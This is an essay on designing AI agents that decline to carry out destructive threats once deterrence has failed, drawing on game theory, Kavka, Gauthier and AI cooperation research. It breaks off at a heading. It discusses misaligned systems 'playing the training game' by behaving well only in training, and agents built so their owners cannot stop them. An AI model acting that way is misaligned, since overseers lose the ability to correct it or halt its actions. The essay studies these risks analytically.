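# Designing AI agents that refuse to carry out threats after deterrence has failed

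## Failed threats and the choice the designer faces

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to punish it. A state deters invasion by threatening to strike back, and a shopkeeper deters theft by threatening to prosecute, though he would lose a day in court. Making a threat here means announcing that, if another party does or fails to do something, one will impose a harm that also hurts oneself. A threat that works does not have to be carried out. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev, 2014), points out that threats therefore burden the person who makes them when they fail, whereas promises do so when they succeed.

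Punishment cannot prevent an attack that has already happened. It leaves both the punisher and the attacker worse off, and if it is destructive enough, it also hurts many people who had no say in the matter. But the threat could deter an attack only if others believed the defender would punish anyway. Cold War strategists and philosophers studied this problem, with nuclear retaliation as the standard case. It arises again with AI agents, because whoever builds an agent that can make threats also determines, deliberately or by neglect, what the agent does after a threat has failed. One proposal is to build agents that refuse to carry out destructive threats at that point.

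### The threat game

The game has two players, a defender with something to protect and a challenger that may attack. The defender first announces that it will punish an attack. The challenger then attacks or holds back. If it attacks, the defender makes the last move by deciding whether to punish. The running example uses the numbers below, which are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender | Bystanders |
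|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no punishment | 5 | −10 | 0 |
| Attack, then punishment | −40 | −12 | −100 |

The bystander figure is large because the punishment is countervalue, which means it strikes what the other side values, such as its population, rather than its means of attack.

Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last move. By then the defender has already lost 10 and cannot recover it. It can stop at −10 or lose 2 more by punishing. A purely forward-looking agent, which weighs only the consequences it can still affect, stops at −10. The challenger can predict this, so it expects to gain 5 by attacking and nothing by holding back, and it attacks. The announcement at the start doesn't affect either side's choice because it doesn't change the payoffs.

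This outcome is the game's subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which each player's plan remains its best choice at every point the game could reach, including the points the plan was supposed to prevent. That requirement rules out another pair of plans, in which the defender punishes any attack and the challenger holds back. This pair is a Nash equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its plan alone, but only because the defender never has to punish. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the stricter test to exclude threats of this kind, and *Reinhard Selten*, a short overview of his work, traces his 1994 Nobel Prize to the papers in which he did so. The Effective Altruism Foundation's 2019 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same test to advanced AI systems and also finds that when rational agents meet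 only once, nobody carries out a threat, because nobody believes it.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explained informally that once a threat has failed, "its deterrence value is zero", and only the commitment remains to motivate carrying it out. A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later choice, regardless of what is best when that time comes. Schelling added that both sides now share an interest in undoing the commitment, but may still fail because they disagree about how to do so and the threatener's reputation may depend on the result.

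Reputation is also the main reason a forward-looking agent sometimes does punish. If the defender expects further challengers, punishing the first may discourage the rest. In the example, the defender would lose 10 in a later attack, so giving up 2 now to punish is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of one such attack by more than 20 percentage points. The 100 that bystanders lose counts only if the defender cares about them. The result that nobody punishes therefore applies to a single encounter or the last in a series.

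People do not behave like purely forward-looking agents even in a single encounter. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), a working draft, reports on a laboratory game with the same moves. In one version, the first player can take $7 and leave the second player $13, or grab $17 and leave $3. After a grab, the second player can accept the $3 or reduce both payoffs to zero. Subgame perfection predicts that the first player will grab and the second will accept.

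The theory adds anger, which grows with the gap between what a player expected and the best that player can still get. Someone who expected $13 and can now get only $3 is frustrated by the $10 gap, and will destroy the remaining $3 if hurting the other player matters enough. Someone who expected to lose out isn't frustrated and accepts. A threat that both players believe raises the threatener's expectations, which makes punishment more likely if the other player grabs anyway. In the experiments, messages containing threats deterred some grabbing and raised the rate of costly punishment. The sums were small and there were no bystanders, but the results suggest that making a threat gives people some motive to carry it out.

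### How likely punishment has to seem

A challenger rarely knows for certain what the defender will do. Let q be the probability that it assigns to punishment after an attack. This belief is the threat's credibility. Attacking then offers the challenger 5 with probability 1 − q and −40 with probability q:

expected gain from attacking = 5(1 − q) − 40q = 5 − 45q

Holding back gives 0. The challenger prefers not to attack once 45q exceeds 5, that is, once q exceeds 5/45, or about 11%. In general, if an unpunished attack gains the challenger g and a punished one leaves it at −h, the deterrence threshold is

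q* = g / (g + h)

which is the lowest believed probability of punishment at which the challenger prefers not to attack (at exactly q* it is indifferent). The formula assumes a challenger that maximises its expected payoff and takes no special pleasure or fright in gambling.

The 11% threshold is low because the punishment is severe. At that threshold, the challenger thinks the defender is eight times as likely to do nothing as to punish, and a slightly higher estimate of the chance of punishment is enough to deter it. With h at 400 the threshold would fall to about 1.2%, while a prize of 40 against a punishment of 40 would raise it to 50%. Because q is the challenger's belief, deterrence can succeed or fail regardless of what the defender would actually do. A challenger who puts the chance of punishment at 15% is deterred even if the defender would never punish, and one who puts it at 5%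 is not deterred even if the defender always punishes.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calculated an indifference point of the same form for a superpower weighing a nuclear first strike, and called it the "critical risk". The probability there was that the other side was about to strike first. A probability above the threshold triggers an attack in that case but prevents one in the threat game. Measures that make a defender look more willing to use force can raise both probabilities at once.

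Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that deterrence depends on the probability of punishment after an attack minus the probability of punishment without one. The simple threshold of 11% is correct only if the second probability is zero. In the example, punishment lowers the challenger's payoff by 45, from 5 to −40. If the challenger also expects the same punishment with probability r when it does not attack, holding back is worth −45r, and it refrains only if q − r exceeds one ninth. The threat therefore fails if the challenger expects punishment with probability 30% when it attacks and 25% when it does not, although 30% is far above the threshold. The challenger must believe both that an attack will be punished and that holding back will not be. Schelling's own model of the deterrent threat also requires the threatener to commit to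 a conditional choice, because a commitment to punish regardless gives the other side no reason to behave.

### Kavka's paradox

So a defender can have good reason to want a disposition and also good reason not to act on it once deterrence has failed. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, raised the moral version of this problem by imagining a nation that can prevent nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would expose a bluff. The intention would very probably prevent an attack. But if it failed, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention to do something one knows would be wrong.

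That contradicts a principle most moralists have accepted without much argument, that intending a known wrong is itself wrong. Kavka replied that the principle is based only on the intended act. A deterrent intention also affects how others behave, whether or not anyone carries out the act, and if deterrence succeeds, nobody does. Lee (1985), in *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence*, set out a parallel problem about rationality, in which threatening nuclear retaliation seems a rational policy, but carrying it out after deterrence fails would not be rational, and it is not rational to threaten what it would not be rational to do. The philosopher David Gauthier rejected the second of these claims and defended retaliation as rational even after deterrence fails.

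Kavka argued that a rational and morally good agent cannot adopt the useful intention, because it sees conclusive reasons not to act on it. The agent would have to either make itself worse first, through re-education that it expects to distort its values, or hand the decision to someone or something else. He listed some "retaliation-agents" that strategists had considered, including people known to be vengeful and machines programmed to retaliate automatically.

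The running example does not fit Kavka's first account of such cases, which required the threatened harm to be no greater than the harm of the offence, or roughly similar to it. Here the attack costs its victim 10, and punishment adds 147 in losses across the three parties (2, 45 and 100). Kavka's later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, replaced this requirement with a broader one, that the probabilities and harms taken together substantially favour having the intention. The example can meet that standard if the stakes are large enough and the threat fails rarely enough. Much of the disagreement about refusing agents is about how rarely, which is a matter of arithmetic and evidence.

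### What changes when someone builds the agent

Kavka's nation and Schelling's bargainers must themselves decide whether to carry out their threats, so their problem is how to bind themselves beforehand. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to make a costly threat plausible even though the threatener would later have good reason not to carry it out: binding oneself irrevocably, staking something one will forfeit by backing down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

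The designer of an AI agent fixes its disposition before any attack has happened or any particular punishment is being considered. So unlike Kavka's good agent, the designer can produce retaliation without corrupting their own values, by building the retaliating machine on Kavka's list. They can also build an agent that will not punish even where a forward-looking agent would. Kavka's first question remains, now as the question of whether someone may build an agent to do something wrong in the hope that the occasion never arises.

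In the running example, an owner who cares only about their own side does better with a punishing agent if challengers can see which kind of agent they face and credible threats never fail. The punishing agent leaves its owner at 0, while a refusing agent leaves its owner at −10. The case for refusal has to start from the fact that credible threats sometimes fail, and from the harm of 100 to people outside the quarrel.

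Doing nothing about failed threats is also a choice, and its result is uncertain. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that people commonly reject unfair offers even when they lose by it, and that systems trained among other agents, or with humans in the loop, may pick up similar habits. But AI systems lack the visible anger that makes human threats believable. An agent designed without failed threats in mind might therefore punish as an angry person would, without the deterrent effect that visible anger provides.

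Because a developer can run the same model in many places, a disposition fixed in the model amounts to a policy for every dispute that any copy gets into. A government, by contrast, decides whether to retaliate perhaps once, in circumstances that nobody has met before. What one copy does in a minor dispute also gives every later challenger evidence about what the others would do in a serious one. Any mistake in the disposition is present in every copy too.

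Inspection matters most for credibility. Software has an advantage over a human promise because its owner may be able to let others read it. The foundation's agenda draws on program games, introduced by Tennenholtz in 2004, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side normally does best by cheating, cooperation becomes stable if both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. When the program governs threats, a challenger who reads a reliable rule of punishment sets q near 1, while one who reads a reliable refusal sets it at 0, which is below any threshold. But reading the program is not enough if something else controls the act. In the agenda's example, two robots must each press a button, and a gap in credibility remains unless each can verify that the code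 really moves the other's finger.

Older automatic systems show what a designer gains and risks. Slantchev explains that a mechanism for retaliation makes a threat credible only if its owner can demonstrate that it exists and that nobody can stop it once it starts. The doomsday device in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* fails the first condition because its builders have told no one about it. Such a mechanism can also retaliate by mistake. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes respond to something innocent, such as a falling satellite, and without human judgement in between, retaliation follows. The United States guarded against a related danger with its airborne bombers. In a crisis they flew to holding points outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a communications failure would tend to prevent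 a strike rather than cause one.

### What a refusing agent is

A refusing agent is disposed never to carry out destructive punishment once its threat has failed. A punishing agent carries out its failed threat even when doing so leaves the agent worse off. These definitions specify only what the agent does at the last move of the game.

For that reason, a refusing agent differs from an agent that never threatens. A refusing agent may keep the means of punishment, say nothing about its intentions, or announce a punishment that it will not inflict (whether its designer should allow that is partly a question of honesty). In the running example, it deters challengers as well as a punishing agent does, as long as they believe the chance of punishment is above 11%. An agent that never threatens may still retaliate without warning.

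A refusing agent also differs from an ordinary bluffer. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observes that nations have bluffed, and that they have also made threats sincerely and changed their minds when the moment came. In both cases, a government that backed down over one territory may still fight for another. A refusing agent will back down every time, as will every copy of it, and its designer knows this when the agent makes its first threat. An adversary who discovers this disposition learns how the agent will act in every crisis, whereas discovering a bluff reveals only what a government will do in one.

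Refusing to carry out threats also differs from refusing to give in to them, which is a disposition of the target. An agent can have either disposition without the other. If the target never gives in and the threatener always carries out its threats, every threat between them ends in destruction. The target's refusal no longer causes that damage if the threatener is an agent that refuses to carry out threats. Remedies on the target's side include surrogate goals, which are extra goals given to an agent so that threateners aim at something whose loss harms no one.

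The refusal is narrower than pacifism because it covers only destructive punishment, meaning grave harm that an agent inflicts to make good on a threat and that does nothing to stop or limit the attack. The agent may still act in self-defence by shooting down an incoming missile, locking an intruder out of a network or disabling a weapon that is about to fire, because such acts reduce the loss of 10 instead of adding to it. It may also impose ordinary sanctions, such as ending a contract, withholding payment, going to court or telling others what happened. These sanctions can deter attacks. In the running example, a sanction that was certain to follow an attack and imposed a loss of 6 on the challenger would make the attack unprofitable without any destruction.

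Some cases are hard to classify. A strike on missile launchers beside a city defends against the next salvo but also kills people who live there, and a trade embargo can starve a population. Someone has to define "destructive", and a vague definition causes different problems for the two kinds of agent. Schelling warned that any loophole a threatener leaves itself weakens the threat, because both sides will want to use it when the time for punishment arrives. For a refusing agent, the danger is that a loose notion of self-defence would let it justify punishment as defence.

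A refusing agent also refuses to punish when punishing would benefit it in the long run. A forward-looking defender that expects more challengers may accept a loss of 2 to protect its reputation, but a refusing agent will not do so through destructive punishment. It also refuses when the failed threat was extortion, the use of a threat to obtain something the threatener has no claim to. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes extortion as a game whose last moves match those of deterrence. The victim resists or surrenders, and if it resists, carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either letting the matter drop or never having threatened. The defender's payoff from punishing, −12, meets both conditions, since the alternatives give −10 and 0. Because the agent's payoffs have the same order in both cases, a designer who wants it to punish attackers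 but never victims who resist extortion must give it some way to tell who had a rightful claim. A refusing agent does not need to make that judgement at the last move.

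## The case for building agents that refuse

Carrying out a threat after it has failed to deter prevents nothing in that encounter, and it hurts bystanders. Some punishments will be mistakes, and if an AI agent punishes on its own, no person has a chance to catch them. Two agents may have committed to conflicting demands, so that each must punish the other. An agent that cannot carry out threats is also poorly suited to extortion.

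No one seems to have published an explicit proposal for an AI agent that never carries out destructive threats, although one may exist, since writing on the subject is scattered across blogs and research agendas. The closest is a short post, *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures*. It distinguishes measures that change how targets react to threats from measures that make potential threateners less inclined or less able to use them, and argues that the two are, at first sight, about equally important. A refusing agent would be a measure of the second kind. The other authors in this debate supply premises for the design but don't defend it, and some want AI agents that can still punish.

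### Punishment comes too late

After the attack, every party in the running example is better off without punishment. Economists call an outcome inefficient when everyone involved would prefer another available outcome. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), the published version of the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda, treats executed threats as inefficient in much the same way as war. The threatener incurs a direct loss in causing harm and may also face retaliation or legal action. The example could therefore understate the defender's loss from punishing, which it sets at 2. If punishing brings a 50% chance of a counterstrike in which the defender loses another 20, the expected loss rises from 2 to 12.

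Punishment adds 147 to the losses. Bystanders bear 100 of that, and the punisher could not honestly tell them that their suffering protected anyone.

A disposition to punish may have prevented other attacks, as its supporters will reply, but that gives no reason to punish an attack that has already happened. The argument for refusal is strongest where challengers cannot tell a refusing agent from a punishing one. It is much weaker where they can, because they may attack if they see that the agent will refuse to punish them. The argument also leaves out reputation, and its supporters have to count any loss of safety against later challengers as a disadvantage of refusal.

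An agent that learned to punish in training might also punish far too harshly. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give a toy example in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Suppose AI agents in training all learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. No agent then betrays another, so the punishment never happens, and training has no chance to correct it for being excessive.

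Human examples are also an unreliable guide. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people do not seem to consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

### False alarms and the missing human

If two sides could predict each other perfectly, nobody would need to carry out a threat. The threatener would foresee whether the other side would give in, and would threaten only if it would. The blog post *Research priorities for preventing threats* makes this point in a footnote. So when someone carries out a threat, one side has usually misjudged the other. The challenger may have mistaken a sincere threat for a bluff, or the defender may have mistaken an exercise for an invasion and punished a party that had done nothing.

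Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, accept that threats can usefully deter socially harmful behaviour. But they warn that making such threats through AI agents effectively takes the human out of the loop, which could be disastrous if, for example, a nuclear submarine's warning system gives a false alarm. They add that wanting a threat to be credible is a reason to hand the decision to a machine that no human can stop. Their historical example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. There would have been little chance to stop it once it was triggered.

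The better deterrence works, the larger the share of punishments that are mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender goes through 1,000 crises. It is attacked in only one, but its sensors falsely report an attack in one crisis out of 200. It will then punish about six times, and about five of those punishments will hit a party that did not attack. Better deterrence would make justified punishments rarer but would not prevent the mistaken ones. False alarms also weaken the threat, because, as Myerson showed, a challenger has less reason to hold back if it may be punished anyway.

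Mistakes can also spread. Hammond and colleagues point out that when many agents hold commitments that depend on one another's behaviour, triggering a few could set off a cascade through the whole network. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that letting AI agents interact freely would make it harder to predict how cyber incidents could lead to escalation.

The obvious remedy, a human veto, can fail. Hammond and colleagues favour keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and limiting the kinds of commitment that AI agents may make, though they do not propose that agents refuse to punish. They also describe a failure of human oversight. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. Research on automation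 bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, suggests that this was not an isolated failure.

The main advantage of refusal over a veto is that it does not depend on an operator who has enough time and is willing to disagree. But the Iraq case also shows how limited refusal is. The missile system was defending against what looked like an incoming attack, so a refusing agent could have shot down the same plane, although it could not have destroyed a city in response to a false alarm.

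### Commitments that collide

Punishment can also follow when nobody has misread a sensor and both sides mean what they say. Game theorists model this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other can still steer, so each has a reason to do it first. Clifton expects that AI agents, or the people who oversee them, may likewise want to commit early to carrying out a threat if the other side does not meet their demands. This is called a commitment race.

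Suppose that two agents meet to divide something valuable. In 30% of its meetings, each agent has bound itself beforehand to punish the other unless it gets most of the prize, and the two make this choice independently. Then 100 meetings turn out, on average, as follows:

| Who has committed | Meetings out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49 | They bargain |
| One | 42 | The other gives in |
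| Both | 9 | Neither can give in, and each punishes the other |

The 9 comes from multiplying 0.3 by 0.3. Both sides punish in each of those nine collisions, which makes 18 acts of punishment. If one of the two agents makes the same demands but refuses to carry out the punishment, nine acts remain, all directed at that agent or its owner. If both refuse, there are none. In a large population where half the agents refuse and pairs form at random, refusal prevents half of the punishments, but only a quarter of the collisions pass without any. A refusing agent spares its opponent and bystanders, but its own side stays exposed until other agents refuse too.

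The 9% figure depends on the agents committing independently. Two copies of the same model in similar circumstances might tend to commit on the same occasions, which could raise the collision rate to as much as 30%. But similarity could also help. Hammond and colleagues describe an agent that avoids aggression against a near-copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

Better communication would not stop agents from making incompatible commitments. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers artificial general intelligences, systems with broad abilities that match or exceed those of humans, which might let opponents inspect copies of them or build successors that are bound to keep a treaty. These measures could prevent wars that arise because neither side knows the other's strength or trusts its promises. But agents will sometimes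 have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and they may even prefer not to know. A reader's comment below *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that an agent could make its threat credible by declining to read the other side's code, so that no prior commitment to resist could deter it. Clifton and colleagues add that making commitments more credible could embolden actors to commit to threats more often, and so increase the total losses from conflict.

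In the agenda, Clifton proposes a more careful commitment, in which each agent binds itself to punish only if the other rejects a particular division of the prize. In the Chicken game above, if each driver picks at random in the proportions that leave the other indifferent, each drives straight on 10% of the time, they crash in 1% of games, and each expects to get −0.1. It is easy to find a peaceful division that gives both more, so both have a reason to accept the commitment. But Clifton calls the mechanism brittle, because it fails if the agents have different ideas of a fair division or estimate the payoffs slightly differently. Refusal does not require the agents to agree about fairness, so it could limit the damage when careful commitments fail.

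### A poor extortionist

Anything that makes a defensive threat believable can also make an extortionate one believable. Hammond and colleagues expect extortion to become easier if AI agents can make credible threats. They also expect that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more frequent, because an agent can attach a threat to complicated demands.

In another example from Clifton's agenda, a threatener demands something from a target. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target resists and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Assume that both end at 0 if the target resists and the threatener does nothing. If the target thinks the threat will be carried out with probability q, it expects to lose 10q by resisting and 5 by giving in, so it gives in only if q is above 50%. If the target knows that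 the threatener is an agent that refuses to carry out threats, q is 0, so the target resists and the threatener has no reason to make the demand.

An extortionist with a choice of agents would choose one that doesn't refuse. The argument is for developers whose models serve millions of users. Some of those users will be extortionists, and a disposition fixed in the model applies to them too. There is a rough legal precedent. Clifton observes that the law typically does not let someone make a threat far more believable by publicly asking to be locked up if he fails to carry it out.

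Refusal would not stop every kind of extortion. A target that mistakenly believes the agent would carry out its threat may still pay. Refusal would barely affect ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because the attacker does the damage before making the demand and only has to convince the victim that the files will be restored. Refusal also weakens an agent's defensive threats for the same reason it weakens its extortionate ones, so the gain is largest where a model's users would make more extortionate threats than defensive ones.

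### Why some researchers give executed threats special weight

Much of the writing on AI and threats comes from people whose main goal is to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, outcomes they call s-risks. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes "agential" s-risks, in which agents cause suffering deliberately, from those that arise from natural processes or as side effects of otherwise desirable activities. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists threats, whether made for extortion or in an escalating conflict, among the most plausible ways s-risks could arise.

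Unlike the damage from an accident, the harm in a threat is chosen for its effect on the target. The most effective threat against someone who cares about suffering may be to cause a great deal of it. If the target gives in, that suffering doesn't happen, so Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* attributes the worst outcomes to threats that are carried out.

Rare but extreme cases can then outweigh all the others. Suppose that out of 1,000 executed threats, 999 each cause a loss of 147, as in the running example, and one causes a loss of a million. That one accounts for about 87% of the total loss. Someone who believes losses are distributed this way will accept many unpunished attacks to prevent one executed threat, though whether this is worthwhile depends on how many more attacks there would be.

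Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, says that avoiding such futures is a plausible priority on many value systems, especially those that put reducing suffering first. He concedes that the scenarios are abstract and often speculative. They add almost nothing to the case for refusal in a dispute between two companies' purchasing agents. Moreover, Baumann's own proposal is to give potential targets surrogate goals.

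A difficulty for refusal here is that designers who worry about extreme suffering are unlikely to build the agents that would inflict it. The dangerous agents are those that other people build, or those that no longer follow their developers' intentions at all.

### Removing spite from misaligned systems

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that developers might still be able to keep such a system from acquiring a preference for conflict. If so, it is worth asking how even a misaligned system will treat failed threats.

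Clifton and colleagues are most concerned with spite, a desire to frustrate what others want for its own sake. Vengefulness is spite toward those who seem to have done wrong. A small amount of spite is enough to change the last move of the threat game. In the running example, the defender loses 2 by punishing and the challenger loses 45. If the defender values each unit of the challenger's loss at 0.05, punishing gives it 2.25 in return for the 2 it loses, so it punishes even with no commitment to keep and no reputation to protect. Any value above 2/45, or about 0.044, has the same effect. Clifton and colleagues also describe unforgiving agents, which would rather punish indefinitely than accept a settlement they did not want. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit.

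The argument that training could prevent this is that developers can see whether training rewards harming others, even if they have no idea which goal a misaligned system will end up with. The 2022 post imagines two AI security systems that learn in a shared environment, where human overseers keep whichever gets the higher reward. Each can improve its chances by lowering the other's reward, and may come to want the other to do badly. This holds whatever else the systems come to want, but the pressure disappears if the overseers stop rewarding them competitively. The post compares this to human evolution. An observer could hardly have predicted exactly what people would care about, but might have predicted from the structure of the competition that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

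A capable system may at some point start "playing the training game", which means behaving well in training only because it understands that this serves its goals later. Developers would have to act before then, because rewards no longer shape what the system wants after that point.

Macé and colleagues describe what acting earlier would involve. Spite could arise because a reputation for it makes others yield, because developers score agents against one another, or because a system imitates people who retaliate when it does them no good. It could also be an accident of how a system generalises from its training. They suggest selecting agents on absolute rather than relative performance, replacing some zero-sum games in training, and filtering out demonstrations of pointless retaliation. They are not confident that any of these measures would work on a misaligned system. The measures would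 work only if motives formed early in training persist predictably or a system's final goals reflect what its training rewarded, and nobody yet knows whether either is true.

Removing spite would not by itself produce a refusing agent. An agent without spite could still punish to protect its reputation or keep a commitment. Macé and colleagues think AI agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour. They acknowledge that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI that seems less spiteful, though they expect the effect to be small. They also plan to look for punishment policies that let AI systems deter others without reinforcing vengefulness.

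## The case for building agents that punish

Challengers attack an agent less often if they expect it to punish them than if they expect it to refuse, and as long as its threats work, it harms nobody. That is a reason to want an agent disposed to punish. The punishment itself is harder to defend, since it comes after the threat has failed. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to defend it in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, contrasted two answers to Kavka's paradox. The philosopher Anthony Kenny and others conclude that forming the intention to retaliate must be wrong after all, while Gauthier concludes that carrying it out must be right.

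### Gauthier's argument

In the running example, a defender that makes no threat is attacked and loses 10. Suppose a sincere threat fails with probability p, and the defender then punishes the attacker and loses 12 in total. Its expected loss is 12p, which is less than 10 whenever p is below 10/12, or about 83%. Even a threat that fails 70% of the time is worth making, because its expected loss is 8.4.

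Gauthier argued from the value of the threat to the rationality of carrying it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the steps roughly as follows:

1. It is rational to do what best serves one's aims in expectation. Forming a real intention to retaliate does so, and is therefore rational.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do what they believe would be irrational.
3. The intention deters only if it would probably lead to retaliation. In a free, well-informed and rational agent, it would lead there only if retaliating were rational.
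4. So retaliating is rational, provided that nothing has changed except the failure of the threat, which the agent allowed for when it formed the intention.

MacIntosh remarks that this sounds like a bad argument, since wishing that retaliation were rational does not make it so. Gauthier's deeper claim is about what we should call rational. The usual view judges each act separately, and an agent that follows this view cannot make a believable threat. An agent that chooses the most useful disposition and then acts from it does better by the same measure. Gauthier thinks that if following a standard of rationality defeats the aims it is meant to serve, we should look for a better standard.

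Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends this way of thinking with a puzzle of Kavka's. A rich donor who is very good at reading intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing. Kavka concluded that drinking would be irrational. But a rational person who accepts this cannot form the intention, and so loses the million. Gauthier would drink, and he points out that most people would let someone strap them to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth if the donor accepted that as proof. Deciding to drink gets the same million without the uncomfortable night.

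### When the threat has failed

Mark Vorobej, whose objection MacIntosh reports, used Gauthier's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. A disposition to retaliate serves the defender best before an attack, but once the attack has happened, the best disposition is not to retaliate. An agent that acts from the best disposition should therefore switch after the attack. That makes retaliation irrational, and by Gauthier's second step, it was never rational to intend it.

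Gauthier replied that the agent had already counted the chance that deterrence would fail and shouldn't count it again. MacIntosh disagrees, arguing that the agent now faces a different situation, because deterrence was still possible when it chose its disposition and no longer is.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind and held that when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it was a mistake, however reasonable the estimate behind it. The toxin case is different because someone who drinks has the million, and so is still far better off than if they had never formed the intention to drink. A defender that punishes ends at −12. It would be at −10 if it had never made the threat, and it can still end at −10 by stopping now, so neither comparison gives it a reason to punish.

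Gauthier still thought it could be rational to carry out a threat that belongs to a policy. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may lose money on one act of retaliation, even after allowing for its reputation, and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose an agent meets 20 challengers, all of whom would attack an agent that never punished. Its policy deters 18 of them and fails with two. If it loses 10 from each attack and 2 from each punishment, it loses 24 in all, against 200 with no policy. It could have saved 2 by letting the second attacker go, but the punishment is rational by Gauthier's test, which compares the policy with having no policy.

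He ruled out "apocalyptic" threats, those that would bring utter disaster on the threatener. If the agent in this example lost 500 by punishing once, it would end up worse off than if it had no policy at all. The agent can foresee that it would recognize this when the time came to punish, so it can't sincerely make the threat, however unlikely the threat is to fail. His revised theory therefore supports retaliation in a long run of modest disputes, but no longer supports the kind of threat that made nuclear deterrence a puzzle. In a later article, *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh judged both theories by Gauthier's own test, which theory would best advance the aims of those who obeyed it, and found problems in each.

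### The designer's version

Much of this difficulty comes from asking one agent to make the threat and later find a reason to carry it out, which a designer does not have to do. MacIntosh separates intending an act from arranging for it to happen. A man who could not bring himself to kill may still hire a killer or build a machine to do it. If the donor offered a million dollars for drinking the toxin right now, the decision would not be puzzling. Pressing a button today on a machine that will retaliate tomorrow is the same kind of decision. The person pressing it weighs all the possible outcomes, including the small chance that the machine retaliates.

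The designer makes the same comparison that opened Gauthier's argument, −12p against −10, and completes it before any attack. Whether the agent will have a good reason to punish no longer matters, because the agent will punish anyway. Vorobej's objection doesn't apply to the choice to install the disposition. Neither does Gauthier's limit on apocalyptic threats, which concerns what a rational agent could sincerely intend. A designer can build a machine that makes threats no clear-headed agent could make, though whether the designer should do so remains an open question.

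The policy argument also applies to AI agents, since a disposition shared by many copies of a model is already a policy. But Gauthier's firm both gains from its policy and bears the losses when it fails, while a shared model spreads these gains and losses unevenly across owners. An owner whose only dispute ends in a failed threat finishes at −12, worse off than with a refusing agent, while other owners benefit from the deterrence.

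Vorobej's point also applies to whoever controls the agent. After an attack, the owner would rather switch the agent off. A challenger who knows that the owner can do this will expect it, so the threat no longer deters. Gauthier claimed that a defender doesn't need to bind itself in advance, but the game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour replied that his calculation makes sense only when a prior commitment guarantees that the defender will carry out the threat. MacIntosh also has to assume a mechanism that nobody can revoke in the circumstances. In its pure form, the argument therefore supports building an agent that its owner cannot stop, and such an agent would also punish after a false alarm.

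A weaker form may be good enough. The deterrence threshold in the running example is only 11%, so an owner who could stop the agent would still deter challengers who expected a 20% chance that the owner would leave it running. Punishment would no longer be guaranteed, but a human could still intervene.

MacIntosh's own solution is to change the agent's preferences before any attack. The agent comes to prefer minimizing harm unless someone attacks, in which case it prefers retaliation to everything else. Kavka and Lewis had objected that a new preference for retaliation might conflict with the agent's other preferences, and that the agent should then give it up. MacIntosh replies that the agent must revise its whole preference ordering so that nothing outranks retaliation after an attack. It is hard to imagine a person doing this at will. A designer could include the ordering in an AI agent's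 specification, although training might not produce it exactly.

An agent built this way punishes because it wants to, and MacIntosh notes that it has no reason to change back, since it no longer has its old preference. He imagines someone who will retaliate on the victim's behalf, but only if the victim first becomes a pacifist. He says the victim should then become one, because that would bring about the retaliation. This is awkward for a designer, because an agent that would give up its own values to see a punishment carried out would also have a motive to stop its owner from cancelling the punishment.

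### Is the disposition a defect?

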